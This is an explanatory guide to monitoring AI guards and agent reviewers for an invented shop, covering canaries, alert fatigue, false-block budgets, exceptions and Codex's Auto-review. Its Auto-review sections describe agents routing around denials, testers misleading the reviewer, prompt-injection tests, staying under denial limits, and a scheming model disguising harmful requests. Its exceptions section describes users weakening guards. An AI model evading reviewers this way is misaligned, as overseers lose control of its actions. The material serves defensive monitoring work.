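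For tools, the best total to compare verdicts against is the number of actions that happened. If the payment system shows 90 refunds and the refund rule has 90 verdicts allowing them, every refund went through the check. If the tool's name changes and the rule no longer applies, the payment system will still show the refunds, but the rule will record no verdicts for them.

A guard that approves every request has perfect coverage, so the firm also has to test whether its verdicts are right.

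### Canary requests

A canary request is a harmless test request that a working guard must block. The firm could invent a nonsense word, put it on the filter's blocklist and send it through each path every hour. If a reply comes back, something is wrong on that path.

The nonsense word tests only the blocklist. henry_coding101's response shows that Azure returns separate results for the blocklist and the harm categories, and one could fail without the other. The firm needs another canary for each classifier, such as a mild sentence that the classifier has always blocked. If that sentence passes, the classifier may have stopped working or may have improved, so somebody has to check which.

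The firm should check that the expected guard and rule blocked the canary, since an unrelated block could hide a failure. It should also send a harmless request that must pass, because a guard that has failed closed will block every canary and appear to work. Refund canaries need a test account that can't pay out real money.

Canaries work best on guards that the operator owns or can configure. OpenAI may restrict accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers, so an operator should ask OpenAI before testing those classifiers.

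The number of canaries needed depends on how often the guard skips a request. Suppose it skips 2% of requests at random. The chance that it checks any one canary is 0.98, and the chance that it checks all of *n* independent canaries is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of catching at least one skip, this must be no more than 0.05:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

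The firm therefore needs 149 canaries. Rarer faults need many more:

| Share of requests skipped | Canaries for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the filter blocks all 149, it could still be skipping some requests, though probably fewer than 2%. A filter that skipped one request in a thousand would have about an 86% chance of blocking all 149.

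The formula fails when the skips aren't random. In the email example, the filter also misses 2% of all requests, but the missed requests are all emails. If the firm sends 149 canaries through the website chat, the filter will block them all and the firm won't find the fault. One canary sent by email would be enough to reveal it.

The formula can also fail if the canaries are sent close together. Suppose the filter stops working for 29 minutes a day, which is also about 2% of the time. If the firm sends all 149 canaries within one minute each morning, nearly all of them will succeed or fail together, and if the outage comes at a random time, they have only about a 2% chance of hitting it. If the firm sends one every ten minutes, at least two will fall within the outage.

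So the firm should cover every path before deciding how many canaries to send in total. Sending one canary an hour on each of its three paths adds 72 requests a day, or 0.7% of its traffic, and detects a completely unguarded path within an hour. The firm should list the paths from its traffic logs rather than its design documents, because a forgotten path is the most likely to lack a guard.

Canaries may need to test specific paths within a channel. For Copilot, they would have had to cover particular mail folders. In AISIX, a guard attached to one model doesn't run when a customer's request addresses a group containing that model, so a canary has to use the same address as customers. If a filter tends to time out on long messages, short canaries won't reveal the problem.

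### When verdicts stop arriving

Canaries sent once an hour can leave a fault unnoticed for most of that hour, so busy paths need a faster alarm. Kubernetes provides some of the data for one. Kubernetes' *validating* (2026) documents a "failed-open" note in the audit log for each check that a broken webhook missed, and Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric* lists a counter of such failures, which an alarm can watch. Without an alarm, operators may not read this evidence. Red Hat's *OpenShift 4* reproduces log lines from March 2025 in which a webhook for handling passwords and keys repeatedly timed out and failed open.

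But a failure counter increases only when a call to the guard fails. In AISIX, deleting a guard's last attachment stops it from running anywhere. The gateway logs one warning, and the failure count stays at zero because nothing calls the guard.

The firm's alarm should therefore compare the number of verdicts with the number of requests on each path. The website chat averages nearly 6 requests a minute. An alarm that goes off when at least 20 requests have arrived in ten minutes without a single verdict would limit a complete failure there to roughly 60 unchecked requests. The email path receives only about 8 requests an hour, so it would almost never reach 20 in ten minutes, and the firm has to rely on the hourly canary to detect a failure there.

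The program that sends the canaries can also fail, and then no canary will get through. The firm needs one more alarm, outside that program, that goes off if two hours pass without a canary result.

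## Setting alerts that people will still read

The invented firm's alarms for missing verdicts and failed canaries should rarely go off, because a working guard produces neither. But the firm's guards produce about 110 blocks on an ordinary day, and the firm has to decide which ones should alert a person.

An alert for every block is easy to set up but quickly leads to alert fatigue, where operators pay less attention to alerts because most need no action.

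### One alert for every block

Suppose 10 of the firm's 10,000 daily requests are harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat all the firm's guards as one guard that looks for harm. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

- Correct blocks: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False blocks: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of blocks that are correct: 9.5 / 109.4 ≈ 9%

This guard classifies 99% of requests correctly, yet more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even the small share it wrongly blocks far outnumbers the harmful requests it catches. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, credits the security researcher Axelsson with formalising it as the base-rate fallacy.

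Reading all 110 daily alerts at five minutes each takes more than nine hours. The chance that ten alerts in a row are all false is about 40%. Someone who marks every alert "false" without opening it will be right 91% of the time, so people probably won't keep reading carefully.

Catching more harmful requests would hardly raise the share of correct blocks, which would still be 9% if the guard caught all 10. The share would rise to 49% if the guard instead wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests.

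Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real guard, the classifier that reviews an agent's actions in place of a person in auto mode. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut that rate to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of 52 real cases. The table applies these rates to the firm's traffic.

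| Guard | Correct blocks a day | False blocks a day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented guard | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The rates come from coding work by Anthropic's own employees and would be different for a shop's customers. Still, even a guard with a very low false-positive rate would produce mostly false blocks at the firm.

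Correct blocks don't make good alerts, because the guard has already stopped the request and there is usually nothing urgent left to do. A false block matters to the customer, who needs a way to contest it, but a single one is seldom a reason to interrupt an engineer.

Auto mode avoids most interruptions by letting Claude handle the block. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a single false block usually leads to just one retry.

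### Alarms in security operations

For decades, companies have employed people to read alerts about possible attacks, many of them in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's networks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people from seven SOCs. In the survey, 12 people agreed that most intrusion detection systems generate an overwhelming number of alerts, and 4 disagreed.

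The title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", but that the team still had to look at them. This is one person's estimate, and most of those alarms were probably not detection errors. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where no security event had happened, from benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected a match but the activity was legitimate. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The team couldn't switch the alarm off without losing its protection against real attacks.

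An AI operator needs to make the same distinction. If a classifier wrongly flags a poem as a threat, its owner should improve the classifier. If a shop that sells drain cleaner keeps triggering a rule about dangerous chemicals, the rule may be working as written, and the shop needs a narrow exception.

The interviewees also wanted alarms to include the reason they fired. Some commercial tools provided only a one-sentence description and didn't disclose their detection logic. One incident responder had lost respect for alarms from tools that didn't show why an alarm had fired. Another analyst wanted to see the text that had matched and a little of what followed it. Without that, analysts had to search the raw network traffic, which they couldn't read if it was encrypted.

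Analysts often lacked information about the organisation rather than the attack. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without mentioning it, even to the networking team who sat next to them. Another had been misled when a customer's traffic stopped on Fridays, apparently because nobody there worked that day. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that alarms should be reliable, explainable and contextual, and that they should support analysts' reasoning and adapt to each organisation.

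The denial record already contains much of the explanation, such as the rule, its version and its owner, but not the context. When the firm's blocks rose to 600, the most useful fact was that a new version of the assistant had gone live the evening before, and no single denial record included that.

People who stop trusting alarms can miss real ones. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target, a newly installed detection system found the attackers' malware. A security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Their study can't show how common such misses are, since it covered only seven SOCs, which they reached through institutional contacts.

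*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at one SOC, about 79,000 a day. The 2026 survey cites a measurement from a single large environment that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks, far below the firm's 9%. At that rate, someone who read 110 alerts a day would find a true one about every three months.

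Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from just six rules of one tool at a real company. They tested whether software could rank the alerts better for analysts. Their method raised an alert's score if the same machine or user had recently set off many alerts, and raised it further if those alerts came from several rules. It also scored rare alerts higher than common ones, and gave lower scores to alerts that occurred at regular intervals, because automated maintenance often causes them.

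They scored each ordering by the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across eight datasets, sorting by the severity the rule's author had assigned averaged 0.72, while the best combinations of severity with the other signals averaged 0.92. Seven of the datasets may be easier than real life because they came from four test networks with staged attacks. The eighth came from a working company's network.

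One of their assumptions is that a misconfiguration can cause a huge number of alerts, but usually from only one or two rules, whereas an attacker working through several steps tends to set off many different ones. The firm's 492 extra blocks look more like a misconfiguration, since nearly all came from one category of one filter. A customer who triggers the chemicals filter, the card number filter and the refund limit within an hour looks more like an attacker. The study reports no test of this assumption on AI guards, so the firm should use it to decide which alerts to read first, not whom to ban.

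Average alert counts can also understate the problem. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that sudden surges do more damage than the usual volume because they overwhelm analysts. If every block had triggered an alert, the firm's staff would have received 600 on the day they most needed to investigate.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Researchers can measure attention more directly with coding agents, by planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones and counting how many people stop it. Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

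Many users eventually stop the prompts altogether. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study of February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by around 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default, according to Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so some users may have changed a setting they had never wanted rather than grown careless.

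The 97% figure is also ambiguous. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97%. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they are willing to say no when there is something substantial to judge.

Separating the two explanations requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

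Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% missed the command near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, found the prompts hard to read, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic published the result while arguing for automatic review, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

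Surveys support both explanations. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so by their own account they skipped the prompts that mattered least.

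*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully checked the agent's code. Knowing about the risk evidently wasn't enough to make developers review closely, since the rate was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who didn't.

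The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped much.

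People may catch more questionable requests when such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Excessive actions were rarer in Anthropic's study, which could explain part of the difference, but so could Yan's plain-language descriptions, shorter session and different participants.

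Yan's study also suggests that fewer prompts won't necessarily make people careful. Another group set its own standing rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. When an excessive action reached these participants, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who saw every prompt. Fewer alerts save time, but the ones that remain still have to give people a reason to stop.

So a high approval rate is weak evidence of anything, but Anthropic's planted commands are good evidence that many people approve without reading. The firm can run the same test on its payments team, which approves refunds above €100. If the team approves 97 out of 100, the firm could occasionally plant a refund for an order that doesn't exist, with the payment disabled. If the team approves that too, its other approvals are weak evidence that those refunds were justified. Salerno and colleagues also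 warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because that would turn a tired person's clicks into a permanent rule.

### A budget for false blocks

In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, a page is an alert that interrupts someone immediately, even at night. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says that a page should be urgent and that the person who receives it should be able to act on it. It also says that the rules that trigger pages should be simple and represent a clear failure. A single block rarely meets these conditions.

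Many blocks together might justify an alert, and Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes how to decide when. A service level objective (SLO) is a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that can fail without missing the target. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period.

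The firm can give its guards a budget for false blocks. Suppose it allows them to block 2% of harmless requests over 30 days, or about 6,000 requests. At the normal rate of 1%, they use half of that. If the rate rises to 6%:

- Burn rate: 6% / 2% = 3
- Time to spend the whole budget: 30 days / 3 = 10 days

Counting blocks gives the same answer, since 600 false blocks a day add up to 6,000 in 10 days. If the rise starts after 10 normal days, the guards have already made 1,000 false blocks, and the remaining 5,000 will last just over 8 days.

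Google suggests paging someone if a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. For 10% in three days, it suggests a ticket, which someone handles during working hours. The table converts these thresholds into false-block rates for the firm.

| False-block rate | Burn rate | A full budget lasts | Google's suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 60 days | None |
| 2% for three days | 1 | 30 days | Ticket |
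| 12% for six hours | 6 | 5 days | Page |
| 28.8% for one hour | 14.4 | About 2 days | Page |

A simpler alert would go off whenever false blocks exceeded 2% of requests in a ten-minute period. But the firm receives only about 69 requests in ten minutes, so two false blocks would set it off. That would happen by chance about 22 times on an ordinary day, even though the firm was well within its budget.

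Google's thresholds need adjusting if the budget is large. An operator that allowed 10% of requests to fail could block every request for an hour and use only 1.4% of its budget, so the one-hour page would never go off. The same problem affects any budget above about 7%.

When a route has little traffic, a few errors can trigger an alert. The firm's email route receives about 8 requests an hour, so three false blocks would be enough to page someone. Google suggests combining small services or adding artificial traffic, but warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures among real ones. The firm should therefore leave its canary requests out of the count.

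Combining traffic can also hide failures. When the safety sheets set off the firm's filter, the false-block rate was close to 6%. Google's rule would have opened a ticket after about 14 hours, when the three-day average passed 2%. By then, dozens of customers who had mentioned a cleaning product would have received no answer. The budget measures harm to the whole service well, but the firm also needs an alert for failures concentrated in one part of its traffic.

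### Estimating false blocks from a sample

A budget for failed requests is easy to calculate because the server can count failures. False blocks can't be counted automatically, so people have to judge some of the guard's blocks, though not all of them.

Suppose the firm picks 10 blocks at random each working day, or 200 in a month of 20 working days, and a reviewer reads each one. At five minutes per block, this takes 50 minutes a day. If the reviewer finds that 182 were false, the estimated share is 91%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

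1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.04

The true share is therefore probably between 87% and 95%. At 110 blocks a day, that means 96 to 104 false blocks, or about 1% of harmless requests. This estimate is easily precise enough to compare with a 2% limit.

If blocks jump to 600 in a day, an even smaller sample can quickly show whether the guard has started making mistakes or more people are sending harmful requests. The reviewer can pick 20 of the 600 at random. If all 20 are false, then with 95% confidence at least 86% of the day's blocks are false, which puts the false-block rate above 5%. An attack is then unlikely to explain the rise.

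The sample has to be random because complaints come mostly from persistent or angry customers, and someone blocked while attempting fraud may complain the loudest. A simple random sample may miss the rarer reason codes, so the firm should pick a few blocks at random from each code and weight the results by how common each code is. A second reviewer should also judge the difficult cases, without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

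Reviewers also get tired, and if nine in ten blocks are false, they tend to mark the next one false without checking it carefully. The firm should occasionally insert a plainly correct block to test whether the reviewer notices.

Sampling is much less useful for finding harmful requests that passed. The guard misses about one every two days, among nearly 20,000 passed requests, so a random sample of 200 would have about a 1% chance of including it. Canaries, the coverage rate, and a review of passed requests that scored just below the threshold are better for this.

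The method also works for approved agent actions, but only if someone has recorded them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, just 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so the rest would have had little to sample.

### What should send a page

The firm should group its blocks by reason code and page someone when the pattern changes or a guard stops checking requests. It has to count blocks from denial records rather than errors, because some providers return blocks with status 200.

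Grouping makes sudden changes much easier to see. The firm's own filter normally blocks 35 requests a day, or about 1.5 an hour. If blocks were independent, an alert set at eight or more in an hour would go off by chance only about once in eight months. But one customer can cause several blocks, so the alert should also require that they come from at least three conversations. On the day of the safety sheets, the filter blocked about 22 requests an hour, and this alert would probably have gone off within 40 minutes.

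The threshold should allow for ordinary variation. When daily totals average around 110, about one day in six will be at least 10% above average by chance, so people would soon stop reading an alert set at that level. An alert set at 142, about three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance less than once a year.

A fall in blocks also deserves attention. If the filter normally blocks 35 requests a day and then blocks none for six hours of normal traffic, it has probably stopped working or stopped receiving text.

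| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A busy path produces no verdicts, or a canary gets through | Page the guard's owner |
| One reason code jumps far above its usual rate, across several conversations | Page the rule's owner |
| The firm is spending its false-block budget at 6 times the permitted rate or more | Page the engineer on duty |
| A provider warns that it may suspend the firm's whole account | Page the engineer on duty |
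| False blocks stay above 2% for three days | Open a ticket |
| One customer sets off several different rules within an hour | Open a ticket for the security team |
| A guard blocks one ordinary request | Send nothing, but include the block in the pool for sampling |

A few individual blocks should still reach someone quickly, such as when OpenAI's monitor stops an agent that has already deleted orders. The firm should choose these exceptions by how much harm may remain after the block, which the guard's score does not measure.

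If the chemicals filter started blocking safety sheets again, the page might read:

```text
Filter blocks: 22 in the last hour, normally 1 or 2
Reason code: dangerous-chemicals, rule version 12
Affected: 5 conversations, all on website chat
Started: after assistant release 48, Monday 20:10
Examples: r-50117, r-50122, r-50140
First step: read the examples, then consider undoing release 48
```

The SOC analysts had to find context like the release themselves. The page lists no cause because the firm hasn't established one, and a confident guess would discourage people from reading the examples.

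One fault can also trigger several pages. A bad release might set off the alert for its reason code, then the one-hour and six-hour budget alerts. The monitoring system should combine them into a single page and update it. Google also recommends sending a page based on a longer period only if the problem was still present in the last few minutes. For a one-hour alert, it suggests also checking the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after someone fixes the fault.

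Before switching on a new alert, the firm can run it over the past month's records and count how often it would have gone off. Once the alert is on, whoever answers a page should record whether it needed action. If three pages in a row from the same rule needed none, the firm should change the rule or have it open a ticket instead, before people learn to ignore it.

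## Granting exceptions and correcting wrong rules

An on-call engineer at the firm may need a day or two to correct a bad rule. Meanwhile, the people it blocks still have work to do, and some of them can change the settings. If blocks are frequent or unexplained, these people may remove the guard instead of waiting for a fix.

### Full access and broad rules

OpenAI has described this problem among users of its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to wait for a person's approval to do anything else, including many ordinary network requests and simple scripts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that users avoid these interruptions. Some switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox,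 and others write a standing rule that lets certain commands run outside it.

In OpenAI's internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". A Python script can delete files or send them to another computer, so this rule is broader than it looks. One settings file even always allowed a command that starts Codex with its restrictions off.

OpenAI observed the Python rules in its own traffic, but it published no percentage, so "a sizable minority" could mean 10% or 40%. It also didn't report how many people chose Full Access, and the settings file is a single anecdote. Users' motives are uncertain too. OpenAI blames frustration, which is plausible, but it made that argument while introducing a product that reduces interruptions. Some users may have thought Python was safe.

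Long before coding agents existed, server administrators also responded to blocks by weakening guards, and 38.1% of the fixes that Xu and colleagues studied created a security misconfiguration. This figure is stronger evidence than OpenAI's phrase because it counts actual fixes, but neither source shows what share of all blocked people weaken a guard.

Weakening a guard can make the statistics look better. If someone allows all Python commands, Codex asks for approval less often, and a dashboard that counts prompts or blocks shows an improvement. The invented firm should therefore search its settings for broad rules every month and ask whoever wrote each one which blocks they were trying to avoid. Often, those blocks will have come from a rule that needs correcting.

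### Codex's Auto-review

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review as an alternative to constant approvals and Full Access. When Codex requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a second agent, rather than a person, reviews the request. It bases its decision on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI uses a separate agent because the main one is working to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

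Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox, so no review took place | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted someone. Auto-review cut the interruptions to 3, a 240-fold reduction, which is close to OpenAI's general figure of about 200. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

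The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were correct. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. It wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 0.9%, because people often approve prompts without reading them.

OpenAI relied partly on artificial cases to measure how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions, because its ordinary traffic contains few real ones. Some tests used prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions.

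| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible changes | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection: all types, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of longer action sequences | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed injection cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench score is also easier to achieve than it looks, because a sequence counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any one action in it, even if an earlier harmful action got through.

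If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and all seven denials in the snapshot were correct, then there were about eight dangerous actions (7 / 0.9 ≈ 7.8) and the reviewer missed about one. In Full Access mode, the sandbox would have stopped none of the eight, although the model's training might have led it to avoid some.

### What happens after a denial

Auto-review gives Codex a reason for each denial, which the bare apologies on Azure did not provide. It also tells Codex not to pursue the same result by another route, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

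Suppose a programmer at the invented firm asks Codex to tidy a test database, and Codex proposes to delete a table called `orders_2024`. The reviewer can't tell whether the table contains real orders, so it denies the request and explains why. Codex might then rename the table instead, which is easy to undo. If the reviewer had returned only "denied", Codex might have tried to delete the rows one by one.

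When the reviewer times out, Codex receives a separate message stating that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. OASIS's access standard makes the same distinction between Deny and Indeterminate. If the reviewer timed out on the request to delete `orders_2024`, the message would indicate that the reviewer hadn't judged the deletion.

Auto-review also interrupts Codex's turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user, after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. This prevents an endless loop of denied requests, but an agent could stay under both limits. If the reviewer denied every sixth request, any 50 consecutive reviews would include at most nine denials, and Codex could continue.

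If the programmer knows that `orders_2024` contains only invented orders, they can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve the deletion. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, so it doesn't allow Codex to delete `orders_2025`. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

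A tired user who approves the wrong item through the override can cause at most one action, and the reviewer may still stop it. Full Access has neither limit. But the override is too narrow for routine work, because a programmer who has to approve the same harmless command 30 times a day will start looking for a broader rule again.

OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox when too many ordinary actions need review. An operator can add one folder that Codex may edit. The operator can also allow a specific command, such as `cargo test`, which runs a program's tests, rather than every command that begins with `python` or `curl`. Codex keeps session transcripts, so the operator can first check which commands cause the most reviews.

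Testers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands that it should have referred to the user. Trębacz and colleagues are working on fixes but don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. In the snapshot, 93% of actions took place inside the sandbox, so an operator shouldn't keep passwords or its only copy of a database in a folder that Codex can use freely.

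### What an exception should specify

An exception allows something that a rule would otherwise block. A sound exception has a named owner, a narrow scope, an expiry date, a record and a review.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls one batch of drain cleaner, and 70 of the firm's customers each want €140 back for a carton. The payments team could approve all 70 by hand, or raise the €100 limit to €150, but a higher limit would apply to every product in the shop. An exception can cover only the recall:

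```json
{
  "exception_id": "x-017",
  "rule": { "id": "refund-limit", "version": 7 },
  "requested_by": "customer_service",
  "owner": "Ana Ruiz, payments",
  "reason": "manufacturer's recall of batch 5521",
  "scope": {
    "product_batch": "5521",
    "max_refund_eur": 150,
    "max_total_eur": 10000
  },
  "starts": "2026-12-07",
  "review": "2026-12-18",
  "ends": "2026-12-21"
}
```

The owner of an exception should be a person rather than a shared mailbox, so that someone can explain six months later why the exception exists. Someone other than the owner should make the request. If customer service could grant its own exceptions, staff could grant one just because they were busy. When the owner leaves the company, the firm should reassign the exception or end it.

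The scope limits the damage if the exception is a mistake. The expected refunds come to €9,800, so the €10,000 cap leaves almost no room for fraud. The exception lifts only the refund limit, so any check for fraudulent claims still runs. The firm can test the scope with three requests. A €140 refund for the recalled batch should pass, while a €160 refund for that batch and a €140 refund for another product should both still need approval.

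The exception should expire automatically. If the firm grants four exceptions a month and never ends any, it will have 48 after a year, and nobody will remember what most of them were for. If each lasts 30 days, only about four will be active at a time. Ana Ruiz should get a reminder a few days before the exception expires. If she misses it, the remaining customers will have to wait for a person's approval, as they would have before the recall.

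When the exception lets a refund through, the record should include its identifier, "x-017". Otherwise, someone who finds a €140 refund without an approval will suspect the guard has failed. The identifier also lets the firm count how often staff use the exception. If they have used it only twice in a fortnight, the firm can let it lapse and approve any remaining refunds by hand. If staff renew the same exception three times, or several teams request it, the rule is probably wrong.

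### Access programmes for verified users

Operators can't write exceptions to a provider's classifiers, but OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that loosen safeguards for users they have verified. When OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026, it gave the example of someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from an attacker who has stolen it. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell the two apart, so information about who is asking can improve its decisions.

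OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* that OpenAI was expanding Daybreak with two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic has one programme for security and another for the life sciences.

| Programme | Purpose | Who can apply | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
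| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and similar work | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus access to specialised cybersecurity models |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Legitimate defensive security | Users whose legitimate work the safeguards affect | Fewer restrictions on some models, but not on Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Internal research and development | Life sciences organisations | Access to Anthropic's most capable models, with looser biology safeguards |

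OpenAI limits the scope of Daybreak well. According to OpenAI, a Blue approval applies only to a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. It is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it for chosen employees or projects. With earlier models, an API request that left out the Daybreak setting got the highest tier available to the customer. Since GPT-6.1 Terra, a forgotten setting causes an unnecessary block rather than an unintended exception.

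The invented firm's programmers could use Daybreak to check the shop's code, but the firm couldn't use it for the shop's assistant, because OpenAI forbids its use in anything that serves customers. OpenAI refers firms with customer-facing security products to a separate partner programme.

OpenAI mentions no fixed end date for an approval, but individuals have to keep meeting its conditions. They need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and those who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Someone who switches off the stronger security can lose the approval, and switching it back on doesn't restore the approval. OpenAI doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, according to its *Request Daybreak Access*.

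### Appeals and a lost approval

OpenAI's appeal routes depend on what the user is contesting. An API customer whose access is suspended for seven days can ask support to restore it early. An approved user whose defensive work is blocked can also send support the details. But OpenAI says that if it refuses to verify someone, support can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it, though the user may get another attempt.

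Several users discovered this in August 2026. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes losing access after more than a month, without an email or a warning. Support confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss and told the user to apply again. The new application returned the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time". Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

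That message covers both failed identity checks and ineligible accounts. A user whose check failed might try again with a clearer document, but this would not help if the account were ineligible. Another user in the thread reported exchanging more than 20 messages with an automated support system without getting an explanation of the account's status. In a second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user noticed that several people had lost access at about the same time and reasoned that a fault was more likely than a separate decision about each of them.

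That reasoning was sound. OpenAI has since apologised and written that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This doesn't make clear whether the fault wrongly took access away or wrongly granted it in the first place. If it wrongly granted access, OpenAI was fixing that error and the later refusals could be correct. The users had no way to tell which had happened. They are a handful of people who chose to complain, and OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts lost access.

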